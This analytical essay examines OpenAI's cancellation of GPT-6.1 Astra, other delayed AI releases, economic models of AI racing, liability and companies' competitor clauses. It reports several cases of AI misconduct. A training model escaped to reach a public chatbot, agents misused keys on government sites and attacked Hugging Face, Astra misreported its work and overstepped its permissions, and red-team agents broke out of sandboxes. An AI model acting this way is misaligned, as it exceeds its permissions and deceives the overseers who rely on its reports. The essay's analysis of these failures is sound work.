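The cancellation came at the end of a week of safety problems at OpenAI. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training that OpenAI had meant to keep offline reached a public chatbot. It did so by exploiting a weakness in DNS, the system that turns web names into numerical addresses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September. It also halted training and evaluations of its most powerful models, and internal work in which those models used tools.

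*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the pause was the company's second in three months. It came a few hours after a separate disclosure that OpenAI agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. One agent had taken information that the Securities and Exchange Commission had already made public and posted it elsewhere online. Another group of agents had found and used developer keys to a Department of Education data service, but obtained only public data.

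A model other than GPT-6.1 Astra reached the chatbot. But the people judging Astra worked in a company that had just stopped its most valuable work because a model had ignored its limits.

On Monday 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it. OpenAI had planned to launch the model within days or weeks, for use in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site that summarises the Journal's article at length, describes the model as better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help.

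The model was worse in two respects than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than four weeks earlier. It was more deceptive and didn't always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also had trouble with what OpenAI calls scope authorisation, meaning it went ahead with work without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, describing a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness".

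Suppose someone asks an AI agent to update a spreadsheet and the file is locked. A lazy model gives up, but a persistent one looks for another way in and may find a colleague's password in an old email. Training that rewards finished tasks pushes a model towards persistence. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, so its two faults, overstepping its permission and misreporting what it did, may have been side effects of the improvement OpenAI wanted. Together they are worse than either alone, because the false report takes away the user's chance to notice that the model overstepped.

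OpenAI hasn't published the scores behind the decision in any of these accounts, so outsiders don't know how far the model fell short. Jain explained the decision in public, but outsiders also don't know who made it, or whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the cancellation or the Safety and Security Committee asked for it. A model that misreports its work doesn't obviously pose the severe harm that the Preparedness Framework covers, so the decision may have come from a separate standard for alignment.

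Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. That objection is sound because nothing in the public record suggests that anyone outside OpenAI could have stopped the launch if the company had interpreted the same results more leniently. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June, asking a court to bar it from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

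The timing was commercially awkward because Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model the same day, and OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models, was the next day. OpenAI still had other things to show. *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) lists GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that comes close to GPT-6 Astra, and a faster service for Astra itself. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the previous Sol in five of eight safety categories.

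OpenAI also introduced Dots, agents that keep working after the conversation ends, with their own computer and browser and access to a user's email and messages. They run on GPT-6 Astra, which the AI Security Institute had criticised the day before. Users can require a Dot to ask before certain actions, which helps, but OpenAI still gave Astra much more freedom on Tuesday, the day after it withheld Astra's successor for overstepping its permission. The two decisions are consistent only if OpenAI's own tests, on which Astra had done better than its successor, are the right ones.

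Public relations probably explains some of the publicity around the cancellation, but it doesn't explain the test results. Scripps News notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and OpenAI apologised on the same Monday for its slow response to an earlier incident in Australia, so the company stood to benefit from looking careful. If that had been its only aim, it could have announced a delay and cited general caution, without telling customers that its newest model was deceptive.

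### How long did the cancellation cost OpenAI?

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it counts the pause from 20 September, the day of the incident. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents attack its own research environments. The agents escaped from sealed-off test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found weaknesses "in almost every one of these services" that had kept a limited connection to the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and decided to train its frontier models without any internet access until it had adequate safeguards. It announced the restart about three weeks later.

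GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. If GPT-6.1 Astra would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a better top model. OpenAI had planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, and GPT-6.2 may well be the result. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

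OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes a model that beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. The safety gain was smaller. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. A similar fault had contributed to GPT-6.1's failure. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions, and released the model.

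The standard seems to have been roughly that a new model should be no worse overall than the one already on sale. That is a sensible minimum, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet it. But it is less reassuring as models become more capable, because the same rate of overstepping then does more damage.

### Other releases that companies held back or limited

GPT-6 Astra came out late and in stages. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. The article suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier company committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders cannot measure the delay. OpenAI also held back some of the larger training runs for later versions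 of Astra until 28 August.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model, when it did arrive, went first to a limited set of organisations. Despite the cautious release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that he believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence.

Anthropic has also restricted a model over its hacking ability. MacRumors (2026) reports that only selected companies, including Apple, can use Claude Mythos, because a model that finds security flaws can also exploit them. Limiting who can use the model suits this risk, because Apple can use the flaws Mythos finds to repair its own products, while a criminal would use them to break in.

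Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic as they stood in August. OpenAI had paused some of its work, while Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Anthropic's position later shifted too, and it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Anthropic's first delay began in the summer of 2022, when it had a version of Claude ready but didn't release it. Its first release of Claude came in March 2023. Dario Amodei has said the company wanted to do more safety work and avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became a household name. This account comes from Anthropic's own leaders and flatters them, but it is consistent with the dates, and the delay probably hurt the company's business a great deal.

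In July 2025 OpenAI postponed, for the second time, its first open-weight model in years, which anybody would be able to download and run. Sam Altman's reason, quoted by the Russian news site Rambler, was that the company could never take the model back once it was out. Aidan Clark, who led the project, thought the model was phenomenal but wanted more time because OpenAI's bar for open models was high, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. The company released the model on 5 August, less than a month after calling the delay indefinite.

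Altman first promised ChatGPT's "adult mode", which would have allowed erotic conversations, for December 2025. That month OpenAI moved it to early 2026, as BGR's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Week* (2025) mentions, while it worked on a way to estimate users' ages. In March 2026 it shelved the project indefinitely. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* summarises a Financial Times report that employees and investors had worried about minors and about people becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Investors are rarely reported as urging caution in such cases, but here they had a business reason, because a scandal involving children could have cost them more than the feature would earn.

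### What do the cases have in common?

| Case | What happened | Who decided, as far as the public knows | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, late 2022 | Microsoft skipped the joint approval | Nobody named | Former employee, on the record; Microsoft confirmed it later |
| Bard, March 2023 | Reviewers advised against launch; Google released it in limited form | Jen Gennai changed the reviewers' document | Unnamed staff; Gennai disputes their account |
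| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About a week of testing | Unnamed executives | Unnamed staff; OpenAI conceded the tight timetable |
| o3, April 2025 | Some testers had less than a week | Nobody named | Unnamed testers; METR, by name, on its own short test |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI overruled testers' doubts, then withdrew the update | Nobody named | OpenAI's own account |
| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Delay of unknown length, then limited access | Nobody named | OpenAI's own account; White House official |
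| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Cancelled | Nobody named; Saachi Jain explained it | OpenAI's statement; press interview |

Gennai is the only person the public can connect with a particular decision. In the other cases, the public knows only that "the company" decided, even when the company was describing its own mistake. Naming the decision-maker matters because people take more care over a risk when others will know they accepted it, and because nobody can otherwise compare one person's decisions across several launches.

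The holds of 2026 came after public incidents, unlike the shortened reviews of 2024 and 2025. By the time OpenAI considered launching GPT-6.1 Astra, its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it had paused training twice, and it was dealing with a lawsuit and a coming Senate hearing. Staff who wanted to stop the launch could point to what had happened in July, while the testers who doubted the GPT-4o update had no such example. But Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, and OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in 2025, without any such incident.

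A substitute also made it easier to wait. OpenAI's best customers already had GPT-6 Astra, a new Sol was ready for the conference, and the company could train the rejected model further. In May 2024, by contrast, the event centred on GPT-4o. A company that releases a model every few weeks loses less by cancelling one, so the fast pace that leaves less time for reviews may also make a release easier to cancel.

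The safety staff also had definite evidence, because GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on tests OpenAI already used, whereas the people who doubted the GPT-4o update had only an impression. If that difference helped decide the outcome, it is worrying, because shorter reviews produce fewer findings and so give a company fewer reasons to wait.

With so few cases, nobody can say which of these conditions mattered most. In September 2026 they all applied at once.

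The larger problem is that the known cases are unrepresentative. In an invented example, safety staff ask for a delay before 100 launches, and the company agrees 20 times and overrules them 80 times. Half of the delays become public, because customers were expecting the product or the company wants credit for waiting. One in ten of the overruled requests leaks. Outsiders would then know of ten delays and eight overruled requests, and might conclude that the company agrees more often than not, when it agrees one time in five. If staff instead leaked half of the 80 overruled requests and the company kept nearly all of its delays quiet, it would look more reckless than it is.

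Some cases may remain hidden, both where a review held back a release and where it did not. The two delays that Zico Kolter's committee requested became public through a lawsuit. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has never named, played a key part in the attack on Hugging Face and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Without the attack, the public might never have heard of that model. The Indian Bing test, a case of the second kind, stayed out of the news for about a year and a half.

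For some launches, the evidence doesn't show whether the date affected the review. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about a month after GPT-5.1 and soon after Altman had reportedly declared a "code red" over Google's Gemini 3. That pressure might have weakened the review, but a short gap between two models doesn't show that anyone cut a test. The work may have been adequate, or staff may have had objections they didn't make public.

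## How does competition change the decision to delay?

Competition adds much more to a company's losses from a delay than to everyone else's, because customers who won't wait can buy from a rival. It can also make one company's caution less useful, since a rival's model may do the same harm anyway. Economic models of this pressure, most of them from 2026, generally show it pushing companies to release too early. The strength of the effect varies between models, and in one of them companies sometimes wait too long.

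A company gains from more review as long as s × Δp × H is greater than c. Δp is the cut in the chance of serious harm, H is the size of that harm in money, s is the share of H the company would pay through lawsuits, fines and lost sales, and c is what the delay costs the company. Each extra week of review usually finds less than the one before, so Δp shrinks, and a company that cares only about money stops when s × Δp × H falls to c. For society as a whole, s is 100%, because somebody always bears the harm.

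Suppose, with invented numbers, that another month of review would cut the chance of a disaster involving Heron by 1 percentage point. The disaster would do $5 billion of damage, the company would pay for 20% of it, and waiting would cost the company $30 million. The review would reduce expected damage by $50 million but the company's expected bill by only $10 million, so the company releases Heron too early. It would wait if it had to pay for more than 60% of the damage.

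Suppose a rival has a similar model ready, which raises the company's cost of waiting from $30 million to $80 million. The company then ships even if it would have to pay for all the damage. But most of the extra $50 million is sales that move to the rival, which are not a loss to society. If those sales are worth $45 million, waiting costs society $35 million, which is still less than the $50 million of damage it prevents. A court could make the company wait only by charging it more than 160% of the damage.

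An agreement that made both companies wait would stop sales from moving between them, but it would not change s, the share of the harm each company pays for. If each paid for 20% of the harm, waiting would still bring it a $10 million benefit at a cost of at least $30 million, so both would prefer to ship. Rules that make every company wait therefore solve a different problem from laws that make companies pay for harm.

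A rival can also lower Δp. If its model is already on sale and has the same fault as Heron, half of the harm that Heron's maker avoids by waiting might happen anyway. The month of review would then be worth only $25 million to society, less than it costs. This is the sound part of the marginal-risk argument in companies' safety frameworks. It is a good argument against one company waiting alone, but not against both companies waiting.

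The example also leaves out the customers who would have used Heron during that month. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) worked out when a company without rivals would choose the release date that is best for society. The ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it pays for must equal the ratio of its customers' benefit to its own profit. At s = 20% the first ratio is 4, so customers would have to gain four times as much as the company. If a month of Heron were worth $120 million to its customers on top of the company's $30 million, waiting would gain society $50 million but lose it $150 million, and the company would be right to ship. Making the company pay for all of the harm could then cause too much delay.

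### How strong is the incentive to race?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses how much safety work to do, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

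A team that lowers its safety level slightly is more likely to win, but if it would have won anyway, it is also more likely to cause a disaster. It stops lowering safety when these effects balance. If nobody knows how able any team is, the balance is at a safety level of μ/(e × n), capped at 1, which is complete safety. n is the number of teams, μ is the range of their abilities, and e is "enmity", or how much each team minds another team winning. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

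"Racing to the Precipice" models a race to build advanced AI in which teams can cut safety to move faster. Suppose that ability matters as much as cutting safety, and that each team thinks a rival's win would be as bad as a disaster (full enmity). If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 out of 1, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls by half, two teams choose complete safety. Knowing more about ability can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises to 67% if each team knows its own ability, and it is the same if both abilities are public. Teams that know they are weak take more risks to catch up, and a leader who knows that a rival is close also cuts safety.

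The teams choose only once, so the model can't show how rivals respond to each other over time. It also has no customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes a commercial prize and tries to measure how much of the race that prize explains.

Gan models three identical labs over a period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Labs that finish earlier are more likely to win the prize, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Gan takes the main numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

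Gan then asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the industry's risk before a lab accepts it. If one rule binds all three labs, the answer is 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard, a running total of risk that is close to a probability when it is small. A racing lab demands 8.3 points, 33 times as much. Gan splits this into three parts:

- 0.25 points for discounting, the ordinary cost of receiving money later
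- 0.50 points for the hazard externality, which arises because each lab counts only a third of the harm it might cause
- 7.5 points for the contest, the chance of taking the prize from the other labs

In the rule above, the externality appears as a low s, and the contest is the part of c that comes from losing sales to rivals.

| Situation in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
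|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with an early finish half as important for the prize | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, with an early finish irrelevant to the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binding three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest at the level that would produce that result. The 7.5 points therefore don't measure how much customers reward being first. If real labs are racing for other reasons, such as their leaders' ambition or a wish to beat China, the estimate of the contest's effect is too high.

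The contest's importance also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if the externality is removed first, for an average of 65%. The order matters because a lab that counts only a third of the harm gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the figures fall to 69%, 20% and 44%, and the externality accounts for more of the gap on average than the contest does. So even within this model, whether it is better to make labs pay for harm or to weaken the contest depends on how dangerous the technology is, which nobody knows.

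Competition weakens the benefit of better safety research, because labs respond by racing faster. When Gan made safety research more productive in a model, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. In another test, one lab alone slowed to the pace set by the common rule, and its rivals cut their research spending only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe fell to 57%. This reduction was 27% as large as the one from binding all three labs to the rule.

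Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that more firms make the race more dangerous, because each firm moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that they do so because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

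Their model gives a more hopeful result than Gan's for a single cautious company. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on its rivals at the baseline settings, and whether they speed up or slow down in response depends on the size of the prize. Neither result comes from observing real companies, so the disagreement is about assumptions.

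### Would companies slow down if their rivals did?

Demis Hassabis said "I think so" when asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses the exchange to introduce a model of two firms, each of which wants both to stop but doesn't want to stop first.

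If the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, both soon stop, because a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and has good reason to follow. If news of a stop travels slowly, the firms may race until a disaster happens, because a firm that stops alone loses profits while its rival continues. They may also race if each strongly doubts that the other would ever stop. Faster news usually helps, but it can also tempt a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, and then both may wait.

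In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can speed up and slow down instead of stopping for good. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, measured as a share of the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster. A firm's profits rise at a rate α with its own progress and fall at a rate β with its rival's.

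Whether the firms race depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the profits from racing. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g) × (α − β). If the risk is below that figure, racing pays even for the two firms together, and they race. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more profit growth, (1 − g) × α. If the risk is above this higher figure, slowing down pays even for a firm acting alone, so the race can't last forever. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

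Between the thresholds, the same two firms facing the same risk may either both race or both hold back, and both would be better off holding back. The gap between the thresholds is (1 − g) × β, so it exists only because each firm's progress takes profits from the other. At a risk of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival races earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing, and even that small loss is enough to keep both firms racing. In this range, how much a company expects to lose by delaying depends on what it expects its rival to do, so a public promise could matter a great deal if rivals believed it.

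Restraint is harder when firms can't see each other's undeployed models. Fudenberg and Koh extend the second model so that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys it. The longer the delay before deployment, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts. In the middle range, restraint collapses if the delay is too long. This applies to AI companies because they often use new models internally before release.

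This is consistent with the 2013 result that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because the two results concern different kinds of knowledge. Armstrong and his co-authors considered what teams know about each other's ability before they choose how much safety to sacrifice, while Fudenberg and Koh consider whether a firm can tell that its rival has kept its side of a bargain. A company could reveal that it had paused without revealing how good its model was.

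These models help show which conditions matter, but their numbers are a poor guide to real companies. They generally assume that every firm knows the risk and agrees about its size, when real companies disagree about both. They also deal with how fast firms develop AI over months or years, and with disasters that ruin everyone. Delaying a release by two weeks to test a filter is a much smaller decision. The model by Choi and colleagues is closer to that decision, because its firms choose a release date and pay for only part of the harm.

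Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. Competitive pressure tied for the highest average severity, and the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments continued as they were. These figures are opinions, and many of the experts probably know the same race models.

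### An experiment with pairs of strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

Each participant played a company competing against one other participant. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it.

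Unsafe choices carried a risk of a setback, in which a player who won or tied lost all earnings from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe gets half the prize, worth 50. A player who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and wins. Even in the 90% group, the setback risk is then only 10%, so the prize is worth 90 on average, which is better than the 50 from always playing Safe.

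The data didn't support the researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers later added the 10% group, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that group played Unsafe more or less often than the others.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. The odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one, depending on the version of the analysis. Multiplying the odds by 2.4 would turn a 50% chance into about 70%. But in the type of analysis they had registered in advance, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

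The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded players' first-round choices. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, being further behind, if anything, lowered the player's odds of choosing Unsafe again.

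The experiment also can't show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every player had a rival. A comparison group racing alone against a clock would have tested that directly. The setback harmed only the player who took the risk, so s in the rule was 100% and players didn't have to weigh harm to others. They were also strangers on a website, with no reputation to protect, no safety staff and no lawyers. Companies may well tend to match a rival's last move too, since players do so in many other repeated games, but this study is modest evidence that they do.

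### When does a company have reason to wait?

Standard investment theory predicts that firms will wait when they are very uncertain, because waiting lets them learn. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that the United States and China are instead speeding up their AI investment, and explains this as a race to move first. For companies, though, letting a competitor go first can be attractive.

In the model by Choi and colleagues, two companies can release their technology now or test it privately and release it later. An early release wins a larger share of the market, but also shows everyone whether the technology is safe. If the two technologies are similar, a company can learn from its rival's release at no risk to itself. When private tests are poor, both companies may wait for the other to go first, and early releases are too rare.

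The level of risk partly determines which problem occurs. In the model, companies release prematurely when the technology is less likely to be unsafe. As that likelihood rises, they make too few early releases, and eventually neither company releases early, which is also best for them jointly. Fudenberg and Koh also find that companies hold back when risk is high. Both results depend on the companies recognising the danger, which may be why most of the releases that companies held back in 2026 followed public incidents.

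A careful company also loses fewer sales by waiting if its customers care more about reliability than about who was first. In Gan's model, halving the importance of an early finish cuts research spending from 50% to 8%. GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own work to users, and many business customers would have noticed, so OpenAI might have lost more sales by releasing it than it lost by withholding it.

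But this pressure works only on faults that customers notice and dislike. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the harm fell on another company. OpenAI said the incident didn't affect its customer data, its products' functions or the availability of its service, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An OpenAI customer thinking only about its own business therefore had little reason to leave. There seems to be no public estimate of the sales OpenAI lost.

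### Can liability slow a release?

Courts can make a company pay for harming people who are not its customers. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, accusing it of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. Bonta blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

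The suit could raise s, but the amount is very uncertain. Xinhua reports that California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. The complaint mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it instead found that both had misled ten million Californians about safety, a hypothetical number, the penalty would be $50 billion.

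California is also asking for restitution and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations. Taking away profits changes the other side of the rule by lowering c. If Heron's maker expected to hand over the $80 million it would earn by shipping a month early, it would gain nothing by hurrying. The state also wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could force a company to do more checking even when it would rather pay a fine.

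California has not yet won anything in court, and its case is about testing and public statements, not a product launch. Still, a company can respond to the risk of losing a lawsuit before a court decides. The Associated Press reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, so OpenAI's lawyers now have more reason to support a safety team that asks for another month before a release.

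Liability can also discourage openness. The complaint contrasts the 80 incidents with the 27 that OpenAI had disclosed publicly. Other companies might respond by publishing every incident, or they might look for fewer, which would make the next review less informative.

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is also relevant to competition. If a court makes only one company pay, that company becomes more careful while its rivals' incentives stay the same, and some of its customers may move to those rivals. Liability works better when every company expects the same treatment.

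Even then, a company can't pay more than it owns. If Heron caused $5 trillion of damage and its maker was worth $500 billion, s could not exceed 10% under any law. Most of the race models are about disasters at least that large, where a government would have to rely on limits that apply before a release.

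## Can one company hold its standard when rivals do not?

One company can hold a stricter standard than its rivals if the standard is a small burden or the delay is short. Anthropic has kept its filters against chemical and biological weapons since May 2025, and OpenAI went 50 days without a new top model after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither company promises to keep a burdensome standard for long while its rivals ignore it, and both have competitor clauses, which make a safety commitment depend on what other companies do.

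### How the competitor clauses work

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then adjust its safeguards in the same area, such as biology, but only if it:

- judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
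- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

Suppose Heron's makers had this clause, and a rival's biology filter let through ten dangerous answers in 1,000 attempts. Heron's makers could raise their limit from two to nine and still be stricter than the rival. The condition about overall risk is harder to meet, because it depends on whether people who want dangerous answers would have gone to the rival anyway. But each company judges this for itself. If five companies each relaxed a safeguard and decided that adding 2% to the overall risk wasn't meaningful, the total would rise by 10%.

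The clause requires OpenAI to stay stricter than the rival it is reacting to, so two companies with the same clause couldn't keep lowering their standards in response to each other. But the least careful company would still determine how far the others could lower theirs.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any such change, so it has probably never formally used the clause. It can also take rivals into account less visibly, because its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) considers the risk from other companies' models when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to that step. But OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so outsiders might find its reasoning about rivals in a system card.

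Anthropic's clause has changed much more. From 2023 it committed the company to pause development or deployment if adequate safeguards couldn't be put in place in time, with an exception in a footnote. According to GovAI, the exception first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended it to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and it would press the US government to act.

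Until February 2026, Anthropic started with strict requirements and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts with lower requirements and promises to go further only in the situations described in Appendix A of its policy.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
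| Rivals are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better, and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

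A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably doubled the speed of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help. Heron, whose problem is a leaky biology filter, is nowhere near this threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) therefore could not use either commitment to delay it, and would have to rely on the minimum standard for filters that Anthropic keeps whatever its rivals do.

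Both commitments to delay would also rarely apply to a model that did meet the bar. The leading companies are so close together that Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that no rival was about to catch up. Even with a three-month lead, that commitment would last about three months at most, because it ends when the lead does. The commitment to match careful rivals applies only if all of them are careful. If there were four rivals, each with an independent 70% chance of being able to show that it had contained the risk, all four could do so only 24% of the time.

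Anthropic therefore does not commit to a delay in what seems the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. It says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

Companies know little about each other's safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it lowers its own safeguards, so if it can't find out, they stay where they are. Anthropic, by contrast, has to do more only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful, so if it can't find out, the lower standard stays in place. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation applies. OpenAI's clause is clearly the safer design on this point, although Anthropic is more open in its policy about how much competition already shapes its decisions.

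Other companies have written looser versions. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 edition of its framework that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. In its framework from the same month, Meta reserved the highest risk level for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, which a model can't do if a rival's model already gives the same help.

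### Was Anthropic right to drop its promise to pause?

Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while the others carried on, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The race models give this some support. In one of them, a developer slowing down alone achieved only about a quarter of the benefit of all developers slowing down together.

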